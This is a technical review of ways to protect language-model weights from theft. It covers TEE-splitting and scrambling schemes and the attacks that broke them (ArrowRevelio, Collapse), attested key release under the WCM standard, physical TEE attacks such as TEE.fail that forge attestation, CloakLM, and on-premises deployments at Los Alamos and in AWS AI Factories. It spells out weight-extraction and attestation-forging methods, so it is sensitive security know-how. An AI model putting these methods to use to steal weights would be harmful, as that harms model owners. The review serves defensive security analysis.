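Zhang and colleagues had already recovered 95 percent of the weights scrambled by one of those schemes, ShadowNet. They also tested four ways of putting only part of an image model in the TEE: the first layers, the last layers, a random selection of middle layers, or the largest weights. In one test, copies stolen from models protected by the five schemes classified between 88 and 94 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 96 percent with no protection and 20 percent with the whole model in the TEE. Moving more of the model into the TEE helped,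 but the four partial schemes had to run an average of 82 to 95 percent of the computation there to match the protection of a fully enclosed model, which leaves little reason to split it.

Direction matching needs a base model for comparison, so it would not work directly on a model trained from scratch or one whose base is secret, but few businesses have either kind of model.

### TEESlice: training only the part inside the TEE

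Zhang and colleagues blamed the practice of fine-tuning a model before splitting it, because by then the private training had changed weights throughout the model. TEESlice, their alternative, splits the model before training. It leaves the public base model unchanged and trains only small added pieces, called slices, on the private data. The developer then keeps removing the least useful slices and retraining the others for as long as accuracy stays within 1 percent of the ordinary fine-tuned model's. The TEE runs the slices and some light steps. The GPU runs the large public layers, so a thief who copies its memory gets weights that anyone could have downloaded.

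On average, TEESlice ran 5 percent of the computation in the TEE, and never more than 12.5 percent. On a desktop computer with Intel's SGX, a common TEE, it was 6 to 47 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. It still took 1.4 to 12 times as long as running an unprotected model on the GPU. Accuracy fell only slightly on average, though one image classifier's accuracy dropped from 79.9 to 76.8 percent.

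The researchers tested TEESlice with the same model-stealing attacks as before. They varied what the attacker knew about the model's design and let the attacker ask the model up to 30,000 questions. The stolen copies were not significantly better than copies stolen from a model kept wholly in the TEE. Membership tests did no better than guessing.

TEESlice has the soundest basis of the splitting methods because the exposed weights contain no private training. But a company cannot apply it to a model it has already fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and these results are for image classifiers. Fine-tuning a language model with LoRA similarly separates a private adapter from a public base. The company would have to keep the adapter separate, because merging it into the base would spread the private changes through the exposed weights. It would also have to mask the numbers passing between the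 TEE and the GPU, as TEESlice does.

### ArrowCloak and the weakness of a shared mask

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence for models that a company has already fine-tuned. ArrowCloak changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret arrow, *v*, to each of them. If *w* is a private column, the GPU sees

*p w* + *q v*

with secret numbers *p* and *q* for each column, and with the columns in a secret order. The arrow *v* is itself a mixture of the private columns.

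In the earlier example, *v* could be the second private column minus the first, (−0.41, 0.78). With *p* = 3 and *q* = 4, the first column becomes (1.33, 3.27). It is now more similar to the other public column (0.967) than to the one it came from (0.377), so ArrowMatch would choose the wrong one. The GPU returns 1.33 + 2 × 3.27 = 7.87. To restore the correct output, the TEE calculates *x* · *v* = 1.15, subtracts 4 × 1.15 from 7.87, and divides the result by 3 to get 1.09. It needs to calculate *x* · *v* only once for the whole table.

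A model protected by ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times as fast as one kept wholly in the TEE, and ArrowMatch was barely more effective against it than an attack without the weights. ArrowCloak's designers argued that undoing it would require solving learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is very hard.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this argument is backwards. ArrowCloak's designers rewrote its equation to look like a learning-with-errors problem. To prove ArrowCloak secure, they had to show that anyone who could break it could also solve learning with errors. Easy problems can look like hard ones, so the resemblance doesn't show that ArrowCloak is hard to break.

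They then broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio. ArrowCloak shifts every column along the same line, so in a table with hundreds of columns that line is by far the strongest pattern. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, found it to within 0.032 degrees. ArrowRevelio removes that direction from both the public and the scrambled columns and matches what is left. In the two-number example, hardly anything would be left, but a real column has hundreds of numbers. The attack put between 99.92 and 100 percent of the columns back in order, and the recovered classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs. It required no queries to the protected model and took under 12 seconds on BERT, a small language model.

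Using several secret arrows weakens the attack, but each one adds work for the TEE. The researchers measured this using BERT on a task with only two possible answers.

| Secret arrows | Recovered model agrees with the original | TEE's extra work, relative to doing all the protected multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
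| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The recovered model becomes useless only when the TEE does as many arithmetic operations as it would without a GPU. Actual running times would depend on the hardware.

### One attack on five schemes

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that the published schemes they examined all combine the same four operations. Besides reordering and scaling columns, a scheme can change a few scattered weights (a sparse mask, *S*) or add a low-rank table (*L*), like a LoRA correction. Any combination comes down to

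(*W* + *S* + *L*) *D* Π

All four methods leave most of each column's direction visible. The sparse mask changes too few weights to alter a column's direction much, and the low-rank mask changes columns along only a few of the hundreds of directions in which they can point.

Some systems replace their secrets regularly so that an attacker cannot keep collecting observations of the same scramble. The researchers' attack, Collapse, exploits these replacements, because each one gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights. By comparing versions, the attacker can work out which columns correspond, then use four of them to calculate and remove the changing low-rank mask. The attacker then matches the columns with the public model and briefly trains the copy on a small amount of data.

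The table gives the copies' average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| Scheme | How it hides the weights | Copy trained from the scrambled weights | Copy made with Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Adds a low-rank mask | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scales columns | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reorders columns | 41.0% | 90.6% |
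| ArrowCloak | Adds a low-rank mask, scales and reorders | 41.0% | 90.3% |

An attacker who ignored the scrambled weights and trained the public model on the same data reached 62.5 percent, and one with the unprotected weights reached 91.1 percent. The schemes' designers often tested the attack in the third column, in which a thief starts training from the scrambled weights. This attack works less well than starting from the public model, so testing against it makes a scheme look safer than it is. Xiong et al. had reported that LoRO kept thieves' results slightly below those of an attack without the weights, while making the model only 1.49 times slower.

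Zhou and colleagues suggested a stronger scramble that mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. It brought the copies' average accuracy back down to about the level of an attack without the weights. But they tested it against an unchanged version of Collapse, whereas a real attacker would adapt the attack to the new scramble, and they did not claim that it was secure in general. Results also varied across the nine tests. In one, the copy reached 67 percent accuracy, compared with 51 percent for an attacker without the weights.

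Their timings are discouraging for all such schemes. One of BERT's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds with the new scramble and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU accounted for only about 5 or 6 milliseconds of this, and nearly all the rest was spent moving data between the GPU and the TEE and restoring the results. A commercial version would surely be faster than this Python prototype. But a scheme that needs very little arithmetic in the TEE can still be slow if the data has to go back and forth at every layer.

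### CoreGuard, Amulet and MirageNet

CoreGuard reduces the TEE's work by using one secret column order for all layers. Wang and colleagues did not test it separately because it scrambles weights the same way as TransLinkGuard, which ArrowMatch had broken. Direction matching should therefore work on CoreGuard too. Sharing one order may even help the attacker, who could use the order recovered from one layer to check the others.

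*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the constant traffic between the GPU and the TEE. It multiplies each table of weights by secret random tables on both sides, which mixes all its rows and columns. Undoing this at every layer would be far too much work for a TEE, so Amulet leaves the numbers scrambled from one layer to the next. But a model also has steps between the multiplications that treat each number separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and these would give wrong results on mixed-up numbers. Amulet packs the inputs to such a step into a larger table, does the step in shuffled form and then reduces the result to its original size. The TEE scrambles the input at the start and unscrambles the answer at the end, so it exchanges data with the GPU only twice, however many layers the model has.

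Models protected with Amulet, from ResNet-18 (a small image classifier) to GPT-2, took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones, but ran 8 to 9 times as fast as they did entirely inside the TEE. A text generator runs the whole model again for each new token, so it would presumably need two exchanges between the TEE and the ordinary processor per token.

Mao and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE and can query the model any number of times. They offered a proof that such an attacker can learn nothing about the original weights from the scrambled ones. Amulet's thorough mixing removes the column directions that ArrowMatch and Collapse depend on. But ArrowCloak also came with a mathematical argument, and outsiders found the flaw in it only after publication. Neither of the 2026 studies that broke ArrowCloak tested Amulet.

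*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images. These networks slide small tables of weights, called kernels, across a picture. MirageNet generates random kernels for each layer and subtracts a secret mixture of them from every real kernel, then adds decoys and shuffles all the kernels. The GPU applies them to the picture, and the TEE adds back the secret mixture's contribution and restores the order. Zheng, Li and Ding tested this against attackers who looked for similar columns and clusters of altered weights and who had up to 10 percent of the original training data. They report that the stolen copies did no better than guessing.

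The MirageNet abstract reports 16 percent less overhead than similarly secure schemes, but the figure is followed by a leftover drafting note to replace it with the concrete value, so it is best ignored. The design may also be vulnerable because, to save time, it subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer. An attacker can cancel out the mixture by subtracting one scrambled kernel from another. If two kernels begin with 5 and 3 and the mixture begins with 7, the GPU receives −2 and −4, and the difference is still 2. ArrowCloak failed because it reused a mask in a similar way, although Liu and colleagues did not try their attack on MirageNet.

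Many of these schemes have faced few attacks apart from their designers' own. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, only about a quarter of the papers on attacks concerned intellectual property. *SLIM*, a newer proposal for language models by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes existing schemes in its abstract as either secure but slow or fast but insecure. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 largely support that description. A company choosing among these schemes now would do best to keep the results of its private training out of the exposed weights, as TEESlice does, and to treat scrambling that needs little computation as a way to delay a thief.

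### Tessera: decrypting weights on their way to the processor

On many small devices, the main processor and the AI accelerator (the chip that runs the model) share memory. This saves money and space, but it also lets an administrator read the model's weights while the accelerator is using them. Naskar (2026) demonstrated this in *TESSERA* on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar machines. Naskar had administrator rights and recovered every weight of three small image and language models, byte for byte, without exploiting any software flaw.

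A TEE can prevent this by reserving memory for itself, but the system and other apps then can't use that memory, even when the model is idle. Reserving 2 GB on an 8 GB phone, for example, leaves them 6 GB. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also treats this conflict between saving memory and running quickly as a central problem in protecting language models with TrustZone, the TEE in many phones.

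Tessera, Naskar's design, keeps the weights encrypted in the shared memory. A circuit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts them 64 bytes at a time, as the accelerator requests them. The decrypted weights exist only briefly, in the accelerator's small internal memory, which the main processor cannot read. Tessera therefore works without scrambling and without sending results back to the TEE to be restored. The TEE mainly passes the decryption key to the circuit when the model loads.

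Decryption should add little delay because the circuit can prepare to decrypt data while waiting for it to arrive from memory. On three test machines, preparing to decrypt 64 bytes took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, while fetching them took 39 to 72. Naskar projects a speed of 22.1 GB per second, or 98.4 percent of the memory's limit. That would allow a 1.5 GB language model to generate almost 15 tokens a second, since each new token normally requires reading all the model's weights. Existing systems that encrypt memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes can be much less efficient, because fetching a 128-byte piece of a model means handling 32 times as much data as necessary.

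The theft was carried out in an experiment, but the proposed remedy has not been built. Naskar estimated its speed from software timings rather than a finished circuit. His calculations omit some of the delays that occur when several parts of a device use the memory at once, and he calls the resulting speeds idealized upper bounds. The design also assumes that the device's firmware is set up correctly, and it does not cover attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or measure its physical emissions.

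A model's owner could not add Tessera to existing phones, because the chip maker would have to build the circuit in. Chip makers have so far concentrated on servers, where NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can run a whole model in a protected state.

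## Releasing the decryption key only to approved hardware

If a server can run a whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the model's owner can send the weights encrypted and withhold the key until the server has proved what hardware and software it uses. The server then decrypts the weights inside the TEE, where the recipient's own administrators cannot read them.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for releasing a model's decryption key only to approved hardware. Confidential computing usually protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, but Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that "WCM protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

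### How a machine gets the key

WCM involves the model's owner, the recipient and a custodian, which runs the key broker. Before delivery, the owner and the custodian sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the software that may run them and the hardware evidence that the broker will demand. The encrypted weights can travel by any route, because a copy is useless without the key. The recipient's machine then has to go through these steps:

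1. It starts the approved software inside a TEE. The software asks the key broker for a challenge, a random value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The hardware measures the software by calculating a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The software creates a temporary pair of transport keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can unlock it.
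4. The processor signs a statement that contains the challenge, the measurement and the public transport key. If the manifest requires a protected GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence too.
5. The broker checks that a chain of certificates links the signatures to the chip maker, that nobody has revoked those certificates, that the challenge is fresh, and that the measurement is on the manifest's list.
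6. If everything matches, the broker seals the model's key by encrypting it with the public transport key. The software in the TEE unlocks it and decrypts the weights.

The challenge prevents a recipient from reusing an old valid statement after altering the software. The transport key makes it useless to run the approved software on one machine and forward its statement to the broker from another, because the second machine would receive a sealed key that it could not open. The broker also relies on a manifest it already holds, because a recipient could write and sign a more permissive one.

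Software can have the correct measurement and still be unsafe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the TEE in AMD's server processors, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. Siddique pointed out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that if the approved software has a function for exporting weights, it keeps that function inside the TEE. The owner therefore has to check for every way the software could release the weights or the key, and repeat the check after each update, because an update changes the measurement and needs a new approval.

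NVIDIA has published a similar design for running closed models in customers' data centres. In its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the owner uploads the model's key and the conditions for its release to a key management system on the customer's premises. This may suit a site with poor outside connections, but it puts the key in the recipient's building before any check takes place. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers the design does not cover. An owner that distrusts the recipient would do better to run the broker itself or choose a custodian with no ties to the recipient.

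The customer gets privacy in return, because the owner does not see the customer's questions or the model's answers. This is a strong selling point for a bank or hospital, but it also means the owner cannot watch for distillation.

### Withdrawing access

WCM allows the owner to withdraw access after the broker has released the key. The software in the TEE must renew its authorization at an agreed interval, or stop serving the model and wipe the key. The broker can end access by refusing the next renewal. Disconnecting from the network does not help the recipient, because the authorization still lapses. If the interval is 24 hours, the recipient can use the model for at most another day after the owner withdraws access. A shorter interval would end access sooner, but a failure at the broker would also interrupt honest customers sooner.

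These protections depend on details that the standard leaves to whoever installs it. The software needs a clock that the recipient cannot turn back, and Siddique told deployment teams to connect the renewal rules to a suitable time source. He also warned that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory. The decrypted weights must also be erased, since a copy of them is worth more to a thief than the key.

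Withdrawal has no effect on a copy that the recipient has already extracted from the TEE in readable form, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA by disabling its download link. It also does not affect answers the model has already given, or a second model trained on them. It does make encrypted backups unreadable, unless someone has extracted the key. An owner with several recipients should also encrypt each copy under a different key, so that a recipient who extracts its own key cannot decrypt the others' copies.

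### What the 91 tests leave out

OPAQUE released WCM as a developer preview with a Python toolkit and a public suite of 91 test cases. The suite has four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases. It covers manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, the rules that apply after release, and tracking models derived from other models. The reference software passed all 91 cases.

Siddique also ran a short public example in which the broker released a key to software with an approved measurement, then refused one to software with a changed measurement because the new value was not on the list. But the example runs the broker and the model's software in a single ordinary Python process, with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

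A pass therefore confirms that the reference software makes the right decision about the evidence it receives, but not that a real server can produce that evidence or keep the weights hidden. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. These are the company's own trials, and an owner would need to repeat the hardware test on the machine it plans to use.

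### Extending the protection to the GPU

The TEEs in current server processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can protect an entire virtual machine. They encrypt its memory so that neither the host's operating system nor the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can read it. Large language models run mostly on GPUs, however, so the GPUs need protection too. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in Blackwell. It describes the version for its newer Rubin chips as the third generation.

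A GPU in confidential mode starts in a protected state and signs a report about itself with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture. It encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor. Blackwell servers can also encrypt the links between as many as eight GPUs, which matters for models too big for one GPU. The protected virtual machine can then send weights to the GPUs without exposing the weights in transit.

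Published descriptions disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted once they reach GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that they do, but its detailed list of what the hardware encrypts contains only connections. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that the weights are unencrypted there, behind controls on who may read them, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. The second account fits the list better. If it is correct, someone who could bypass those controls and read the GPU's memory directly would find readable weights.

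The protection used to be expensive, but its cost has fallen to a few percent on the newest hardware with well-tuned software.

| Hardware | Model | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
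| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 1.0% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla (2026). They report the gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent of the slower, confidential speed, while the table gives them as percentages of the unprotected speed. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first word of an answer. The researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity as a starting point.

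Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that the slowdown depends heavily on software settings. On the same B200 hardware, unadapted serving software lost 30 to 40 percent of its performance. This happens because a GPU receives its work as a long series of small commands, and in confidential mode each command crosses an encrypted channel, which raised the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that imitated a language model, one step of text generation needed about 181 commands, and sending them one by one made the step take 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. Recording the whole series in advance and launching it at once reduced the slowdown to 4 percent.

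Training had a higher overhead, 10 to 13 percent on eight GPUs, because the GPUs have to exchange so much encrypted data. A recipient fine-tuning an exported model inside the TEE should expect this overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead for answering questions on the H200, a later Hopper chip, shrinks as the inputs get longer and the machine processes more of them at once.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports an average performance loss of just under 4 percent across 14 settings. The loss was 2 percent or less in only two of them, despite the headline claim of 98 percent of normal performance. Even so, the loss is small compared with the slowdowns from the splitting schemes.

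These benchmarks measure only speed. Asad and Grunseid state that they did not test whether the protection holds, and the Mozilla group had left the Secure Boot security setting off. The protected area is also limited in size. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest covers a single rack of Rubin GPUs, and one unprotected machine in a group is enough to break the protection.

### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

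The broker trusts a machine because the machine's signature traces back to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine this trust. All three require physical access to a server, where the attacker fits a small device between the memory and the rest of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, exploit the fact that Intel's and AMD's TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result.

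Battering RAM and WireTap affected servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap's discoverers extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE. In answers quoted in the forum post *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, they said that anyone with such a key could pass off an exposed machine as genuine SGX hardware.

TEE.fail, an attack published on 28 October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended the danger to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. It required less than $1,000 of off-the-shelf equipment. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, and the attack takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives a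 time of about 15 minutes, which is still short enough for a maintenance visit.

The researchers obtained secret keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that these included, in some cases, attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status". They used one of these keys to forge a TDX statement with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They could also use stolen processor keys against NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without a TEE while the attestation still appeared valid.

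For a scheme like WCM, a stolen attestation key is worse than a one-time leak of memory contents. A recipient with the key could answer the broker's challenge from an ordinary computer by copying the approved measurement from the manifest, adding its own transport key and signing the result. The certificates, challenge and measurement would all be correct, so the broker would encrypt the model's key to the recipient's transport key, and the recipient could decrypt it. This would work even if the serving software had no flaws. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this problem.

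A broker can refuse a chip if it knows the chip's key has been stolen, but a careful thief would use the key only once and keep the theft secret. The broker can also accept only machines on a list. That would stop outsiders with a key from some other server, but not the recipient, whose own servers are on the list.

### The vendors' reply and the attacks of 2026

Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs were never meant to withstand such physical attacks. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), says that the new research does not change the company's earlier position. AMD planned no firmware update, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. NVIDIA also lists physical attack among the things its design for customers' data centres does not protect against.

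A software update could not fix the underlying problem, which lies in the circuits that encrypt memory. Intel's older SGX for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. But bringing similar protection to servers requires new chips, and machines already installed would remain vulnerable.

Some attestation secrets can be stolen without touching the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the root secret behind its attestation keys. An owner can leave Milan machines off the manifest, but it can't assume that newer chips have no comparable flaw, because researchers have broken TEEs repeatedly. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists software attacks on AMD's and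 Intel's TEEs in 2023 and 2024, as well as HyperTheft, a 2024 method that extracted model weights by watching patterns in encrypted data.

Other researchers have proposed ways to use this hardware despite its physical weakness. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation identifies the chip and the software, but does not show where the machine is or who can open it. It proposes adding assurance that the machine is in a trusted provider's data centre. This assumes that nobody tampered with the machine before it arrived, and that the provider clears the machine's sensitive keys if it leaves. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization endorse TEEs, so that trust would not depend solely on a chip maker's signature.

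### When the recipient owns the building

The vendors' exclusion is reasonable for a large cloud. The operator guards its data centres and often keeps their locations secret, and its reputation would suffer badly if its staff tampered with customers' servers. A technician would also have to find the right machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends that a neutral company host the hardware when one party has a reason to cheat, and names cloud providers as natural candidates.

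On-premises deployment removes this protection. The customer has physical access to the server, the administrator's password and unlimited time, and it is also the party that gains most from a readable copy of the model. It can attack its own server without anyone noticing, using equipment that costs almost nothing compared with training a large model. Safeguards for cloud deployments, such as proof that the machine is in a neutral data centre, do not apply because the customer wants to run the model in its own building.

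That makes some of the vendors' claims hard to accept as written. NVIDIA writes that the owner of a model deployed on-premises "retains exclusive control" of the weights and source code. This is true if the customer attacks only through software, because its administrators cannot read the protected memory with their usual tools, but not if the customer is willing to open the server. Buyers and sellers of on-premises services like those from AWS and Google, which the next section describes, need to agree on who may physically touch the machines as well as which chips the machines contain.

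Attested key release is still worth having when the server is in the recipient's building. It stops curious administrators, network intruders and disk thieves from reading the weights, and the LLaMA and Miqu leaks required only access to readable files. To get the weights, a recipient would have to tamper with the hardware deliberately, which most companies with a contract and a reputation to protect will not do. If the model is valuable enough to tempt a hostile state, or if such a state can pressure the recipient, the owner should put the server in a third party's data centre, or guard and inspect it in the recipient's. If it can do neither, it should keep the weights on its own systems.

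### CloakLM: hiding the layout of the weights

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues at Georgia Tech described in June 2026, needs no special hardware. It is meant to protect against attackers who can copy raw data from a GPU's memory, or from the connection that feeds it, but don't control the software that runs the model. They might have a device attached to the server, or control a neighbouring machine or a GPU on the same network.

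Raw data is useful to them because serving software is tidy. It puts each table of weights in one long stretch of memory, and usually loads the layers in order, so a thief can tell from the position of the data which part of the model it belongs to. CloakLM destroys this order in three ways:

- It sends extra, harmless traffic over the connection between processor and GPU, which slows down anyone copying data through it.
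- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights over the GPU's memory in pages of 2 MB, and can reshuffle the pages while the model runs.

The GPU keeps an index of where each page has gone, so the model's answers do not change.

In Llama 3.1 8B, over 91 percent of the weights' address ranges had neighbouring pages in physical memory before the change, and 2.4 percent did afterwards. The researchers then tried to rebuild models from copies of the memory by testing different orders of the pieces until one gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. 64 MB fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) orders, too many to test in that time.

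They also emulated an attack that eavesdrops on the connection. The attack copied a small image classifier perfectly until they shuffled the layers, which reduced the copy's accuracy from about 90 to 50 percent, no better than guessing between two classes. Adding extra traffic was less effective. It increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which would hardly hinder someone with a device hidden in the server.

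CloakLM adds little delay. On NVIDIA L40S GPUs, loading took an extra 9 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. Each shuffle of the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The researchers saw no slowdown in the model's answers when they reshuffled only once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. One shuffle at the start is enough against a thief who copies the memory only once.

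However, Jain and colleagues assume that the server's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can read the index and put the pages back in order. That assumption rules out most exported models. It may hold when a model's owner rents a server and runs its own software on it, but it fails when the recipient has administrator rights on its own server and could copy the weights while the software loads them.

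Fine-tuned models may have a further weakness. CloakLM moves pages of about a million 16-bit weights each, without changing the weights themselves. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that an attacker with the public base model could probably recognize each page by comparing it with the original, much as ArrowMatch recognized scrambled columns. Neither of the attacks the researchers tested used a base model. They say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

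Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing, and the combination makes some sense. The recipient's administrators could not read the index if it were kept inside a protected virtual machine, so scattering the pages would hinder anyone who read the GPU's unencrypted memory directly. It would not help against a forged attestation, which gives the recipient the key to the original files, where the weights are still in order.

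## Closed frontier models on the customer's premises: Los Alamos and AWS AI Factories

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed, meaning that their developers sell access to them but do not publish the weights. Customers used to reach such models only on servers run by the developer or a large cloud company. Some developers now let their models run in other organizations' buildings, where physical attacks like TEE.fail are easiest. In 2025 OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, relying on the guarded government site to protect the model. In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering Claude in customers' own data centres, where Anthropic is relying on AWS to run the machines.

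### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Under a January 2025 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). Los Alamos would share the supercomputer with researchers from two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

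Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but even a few terabytes fit on a drive smaller than a paperback. Carrying the weights by hand kept them off every network between the two organizations, but it also put a complete model in cases that could be stolen, which explains the guards. OpenAI may have taken the sensible precaution of encrypting the drives and sending the key separately, but neither organization has said so.

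It is slightly unclear how well protected Venado was when the weights arrived. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), first published on 8 May, described Venado as moving to a classified network. Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists used the system for a wide range of research before then. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was running o3. If the August date is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on a less protected network, though the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

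Scientists at the three laboratories now use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages. They have black-box access, so most of them presumably cannot open the weight files. Only Venado's administrators and others with access to its storage could do so, and the number of these people is not public.

Los Alamos is about as safe a recipient as a developer could find. It already guards nuclear secrets that foreign states want at least as much as they want o3, and its isolated network resembles what RAND prescribes for its highest security level. The laboratory doesn't sell AI models, so it would gain little commercially from a stolen copy. Security clearances reduce the risk that a disloyal or careless employee will leak the model, but don't eliminate it.

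OpenAI has less control over how the laboratories use the model. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on safety from its researchers with security clearances. But the model runs on a classified network with no outside connection, so OpenAI cannot monitor users' questions remotely or close an account. Its review depends on what the laboratories show those researchers. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled over limits on the military use of Claude. In a similar dispute with the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories, OpenAI could refuse to supply new models but could not switch off the one inside Los Alamos.

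New versions presumably require another delivery by hand. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, confirmed that the company had "advanced reasoning models" on Venado but did not name them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had replaced o3. There will probably be more deliveries, since a newsletter from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Mission, a new supercomputer intended to run "frontier-scale AI models" alongside weapons simulations. Each replacement leaves an old copy to erase, and supercomputers at Los Alamos last only three to five years. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said publicly who is responsible for the old drives.

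Fine-tuning could make it harder for OpenAI to get its weights back. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests before 1992, and Vox describes the records of those tests as training data for AI. Nobody has announced that the laboratories have trained o3 on them. If they did, the new weights could contain memorized fragments of nuclear secrets, and the government could hardly let OpenAI inspect or retrieve them.

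### How an AWS AI Factory works

AWS offers to bring its own machines and staff to customers that lack armed guards and a classified network, as most do. It launched AI Factories in December 2025, advertising them as a quicker way for organizations to get AI infrastructure into their own data centres (AWS, 2025). It added Claude on 2 December 2026.

The customer supplies the space and power. AWS installs the AI processors (NVIDIA's GPUs or its own Trainium chips), the network and the storage, and operates everything. Only the customer, or a group it chooses (such as several agencies of one government), can use the installation. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026), a critical German-language analysis, quotes TechCrunch's description of the product as "what was once called a private cloud".

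Customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS's ordinary cloud customers also use to access models from many developers. At a bank, for example, an employee's program sends a question to Bedrock, processors in the bank's own data centre run the model, and the answer comes back without the question leaving the building. The bank gets the same black-box access as a cloud customer. It does not receive the weights as files or administer the servers that hold them.

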